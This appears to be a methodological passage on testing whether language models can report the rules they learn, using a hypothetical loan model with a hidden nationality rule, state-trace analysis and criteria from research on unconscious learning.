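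*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. The researchers altered a model's internal activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in the model's original training, a simple classifier reading the model's activity identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. But the researchers had trained the classifier on 288 labeled trials and gave the model no examples. The gap also depended on which layer they altered. In the finished base model, 89.6% of answers were correct when they altered an early layer, compared with 37.7% for a slightly later one.

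This result is good evidence that the information was present before the model could report it. It isn't a fair measure of the delay, because the classifier was trained on the task. A loan experiment would have the same problem if a trained classifier could detect the nationality rule at p = 0.7 but the model could describe it only at p = 0.9.

### Making the two tests comparable

Matching the chance levels is the easiest part, which the grid already does by subtracting the controls' flips and correcting for guesses. The researcher can then put the nationality rule in an untrained model's prompt and give the model both tests. If the model follows the instruction on nearly every pair but describes it correctly in only 70% of its answers, the other 30% fail for reasons unrelated to learning.

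In the example with one link, dividing the third score by 0.7 lowers its threshold from 0.92 to 0.85. The remaining gap comes from requiring both the attribute and the direction. The researcher could make the adoption test equally strict by requiring the decision to change on two separate pairs, which happens with probability x² if the pairs are independent. Both thresholds would then be 0.85, with no apparent delay between them.

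Real models don't come with these formulas, so a researcher can't be sure that everything is matched. Chapman and Chapman recommend using only normal subjects to match tests on reliability, spread of scores and item difficulty. For the loan study, the researcher could choose items using models trained on other rules, such as the folder color rule, so that the nationality results couldn't influence which items stayed in the test.

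Changing the criterion also helps. In the example, adoption passes 10% at p = 0.55 and the any-of-five score passes it at p = 0.57, but the any-of-five score passes 50% first. An order that reverses like this depends on the scoring. An order that stays the same can still come from the scoring, since x² is below x at every p between 0.5 and 1. The researcher should publish both complete curves so that readers can try other criteria.

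A gap between self-report and behavior can remain after correcting for measurement noise. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as refusing too often and adding disclaimers, then had people rate the models' behavior. Across five traits, self-reports correlated with the ratings at only 0.09 on average. Correcting for unreliable ratings left four of the five correlations near zero. For the fifth, wordiness, the uncorrected correlation was 0.40, which is 71% of the highest value that the ratings' reliability allowed. A loan study should make a similar correction before attributing a gap to the model.

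When a model never names the rule in testing, the write-up should give an upper limit on how often it might still do so. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), experimenters changed models' internal activity to induce states such as pain and sadness, then tested whether this let the models name an emotion they could not infer from the text alone. In 106 of 108 combinations of settings, it never did. The paper reports an upper limit of 2.5% for these combinations, with 95% confidence, instead of concluding that the ability is absent. For the loan model, no correct answers in 100 independent attempts would give an upper limit of about 3%. Repeated answers from one model are not fully independent, so the true limit would be higher.

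### Two criteria from research on unconscious learning

People can also seem to follow rules they cannot state. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the experimental evidence for unconscious learning and found none of it satisfactory. They proposed two criteria for such experiments, and both apply to the loan study.

The *information criterion* requires the researcher to ask about the information that changed the person's behavior. In one experiment, a target appeared in one of four areas of a screen. Its position on every seventh trial depended on its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. People got faster at finding it over thousands of trials, but could not report any complete sequence of positions. The position on trial 6 alone made some positions on trial 7 twice as likely as others. People could have become faster by learning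 this simpler pattern, but the experimenters would have given them no credit for describing it.

Suppose most Canadian applicants in the loan file give their income in Canadian dollars. A model that learned to approve applications using that currency might give the accurate description "I look at the currency", and the researcher would mark this as a failure to name the nationality rule. To meet the information criterion, the researcher has to show that changing only the nationality changes the decision, then grade the model's description against whatever affects its decisions.

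The *sensitivity criterion* requires the test of awareness to detect all relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does. Otherwise, a person might use conscious knowledge to perform the task but fail to recall it when questioned. Shanks and St. John suggest making the two tests as similar as possible and changing only the instructions.

In the usual loan tests, the adoption test shows the model an application like those in its training data, while the report test asks a general question in an empty conversation. This difference can matter. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that when self-reports and behavior came from the same session, models' detailed self-reports agreed with their behavior about as well as people's do, but for most models the agreement collapsed when they came from separate sessions.

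The researcher could therefore add a third test that shows an undecided application and asks which detail would most affect the decision. The main report test leaves out the application because it mentions nationality, but here the controls would see the same hint. If models that follow nationality name it no more often than the controls do, a lack of reminders becomes a much less likely explanation for their failure to name it in the main test. If they name it more often, they had information that they didn't report when asked the general question.

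Questioning people while they learn can change what they learn. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment in which asking people about relationships during learning raised the share of those relationships they seemed aware of from 18% to 77%. Loan models avoid this problem because a researcher can question a saved copy as often as necessary without affecting the original training run.

### Plotting report against adoption

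*State-trace analysis* compares two measures without requiring them to be equally difficult. The researcher plots one point for each combination of settings, with adoption on the horizontal axis and report on the vertical. If a single quantity drives both measures, and neither falls when that quantity rises, the points should lie on one rising curve, apart from noise. A harder report test would change the curve's shape, but it couldn't make report fall as adoption rose.

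The column for 2,000 steps gives the points (0, 0), (10, 5), (25, 15), (60, 35), (80, 60) and (95, 70). They lie on a rising curve, so one quantity could explain them all, even though the two thresholds differ. But this test is weak, because varying any single setting produces a rising curve if increasing that setting raises both measures.

Combining the dials gives a stronger test. Two of the invented results are:

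| Setting | Adoption | Report |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, 500 steps | 90% | 20% |
| p = 0.9, 4,000 steps | 40% | 60% |

Moving from the upper setting to the lower one reduces adoption but increases report. A single quantity that raises both measures could not produce this pattern, however noisy or strict the report test is. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, call two such points *discordant* and point out that an adaptive search can look for them. Extra loan runs would be better used for that search than for measuring one threshold more precisely.

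The grid's 144 settings form 10,296 pairs, so some will look discordant by chance. After choosing a promising pair, the researcher should train new models at both settings to check whether the pattern holds. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, for example, the rate of correct reports about switching to French fell slightly at the last checkpoint, although the behavior was strongest there. The experimenters attribute the drop to noise.

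A weak correlation between the measures is not enough to show that they depend on different quantities. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models worked out rules by playing text games. Across 48 model-task combinations, the rank correlation between how well models stated the rules and how efficiently they played was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some tasks' rules may be easy to use but hard to describe, which would lower the correlation even if both measures depended on a single quantity within each task.

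Runs that failed to learn can also create false differences. Shanks and St. John discuss an experiment in which a distracting task seemed to hinder one kind of learning but help another. Shanks and Green repeated the experiment but could not reproduce this result. They suggested that the original analysis had included people who had learned very little. In the loan study, the researcher should decide in advance how to identify collapsed runs, then draw the plot with and without them.

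### What a discordant pair means

A discordant pair shows that at least two things differ between the settings, but not what they are. In the loan grid, they could be the strength of the nationality rule and the strength of the income rule. At 4,000 steps, the model may have learned both rules but base more decisions on income. Repeating the experiment with random exceptions would test this, because income would no longer compete with nationality. If discordant pairs remain, it becomes more plausible that the second difference is the model's ability to put the rule into words.

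Ashby and Bamber warn against treating the number of quantities as the number of mental systems. In their example, a cannonball's flight depends on two quantities, its vertical and horizontal speeds. One person could call the flight a single process, because Newton's laws explain all of it. Another could call it two processes, and a third could also count two but divide the flight differently. State-trace analysis cannot decide between these descriptions. A loan model with two varying quantities therefore needn't have one system for decisions and another for self-description.

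A rising curve also doesn't show that following and naming always go together. It rules out discordant pairs, but adoption can still change between settings while report stays at zero. Psychologists disagree about how much this matters. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes argue that most of the evidence for two systems of category learning disappears under state-trace analysis. Ashby and Bamber reply that the 28 studies in question had looked for changes in one measure without changes in the other, which a rising curve cannot rule out. Their logic is right, but the curve still removes one reason for believing in two systems.

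Comparisons of neural networks also need to control for the learning rate. The similarly titled *State-trace analysis* simulated learning in a small recurrent network, which processes sequences one item at a time. Changing only the learning rate produced separate curves on the plot. If the loan researcher used different learning rates for different data volumes, that difference alone could produce separate curves.

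The delay found by Atkinson and colleagues looks less conclusive on such a plot. Choices and self-reports both became more accurate between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so these two points are consistent with a single quantity underlying both, with the report test being harder. Self-report accuracy is measured against choices that were themselves changing, so its early fall may not provide a true discordant pair. Atkinson and colleagues also calculated how well the reports matched the planted preferences, which would be a better vertical axis because those preferences stay fixed.

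Their experiment with early layers comes closer to separating the two abilities. The self-reports improved but the choices did not, so better learning of the choices is unlikely to explain the improvement. Plotting several such models on the same fixed axes would show whether any pair is clearly discordant.

### Common failures and what to demand

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
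| Some runs collapse | They approve or reject almost everyone | Count them separately and add seeds |
| Models guess the rule | Controls also name nationality | Correct for guessing and repeat with the folder rule |
| Training damages conversation | The model can't repeat a rule from its prompt | Mix in ordinary conversation and retrain |
| The model learns another cue | Changing only the nationality has no effect | Find the cue and remove it from the file |
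| Two dials move together | Data volume matters at equal passes but not at equal steps | Compare runs with the same number of steps |
| Saved copies are unfinished | They differ from separate runs of the same length | Give each copy its own cooldown |
| A curve crosses twice | Both ends of the range fail but the middle passes | Map a coarse grid before searching |
| The scoring determines the order | Following and naming swap places at another criterion | Publish both curves and match the scoring |
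| The report test is too hard | Scores are near zero at every setting | Give an upper limit and add an easier test |
| Noise creates a discordant pair | New seeds remove it | Test the pair again before interpreting it |

Before accepting the claim that "the model follows the rule before it can name it", a reader should ask for:

- results at several values of p and several training lengths, with every run visible
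- proof that changing the hidden attribute alone changes the decision
- the guess rate of models trained on the same inputs without the rule
- both tests' scores for a model that has the rule in its prompt
- thresholds at more than one criterion, with confidence intervals that include variation between seeds
- a report test that gives the model as many reminders as the adoption test does
- a plot of report against adoption across at least two dials, with any discordant pair confirmed on new runs
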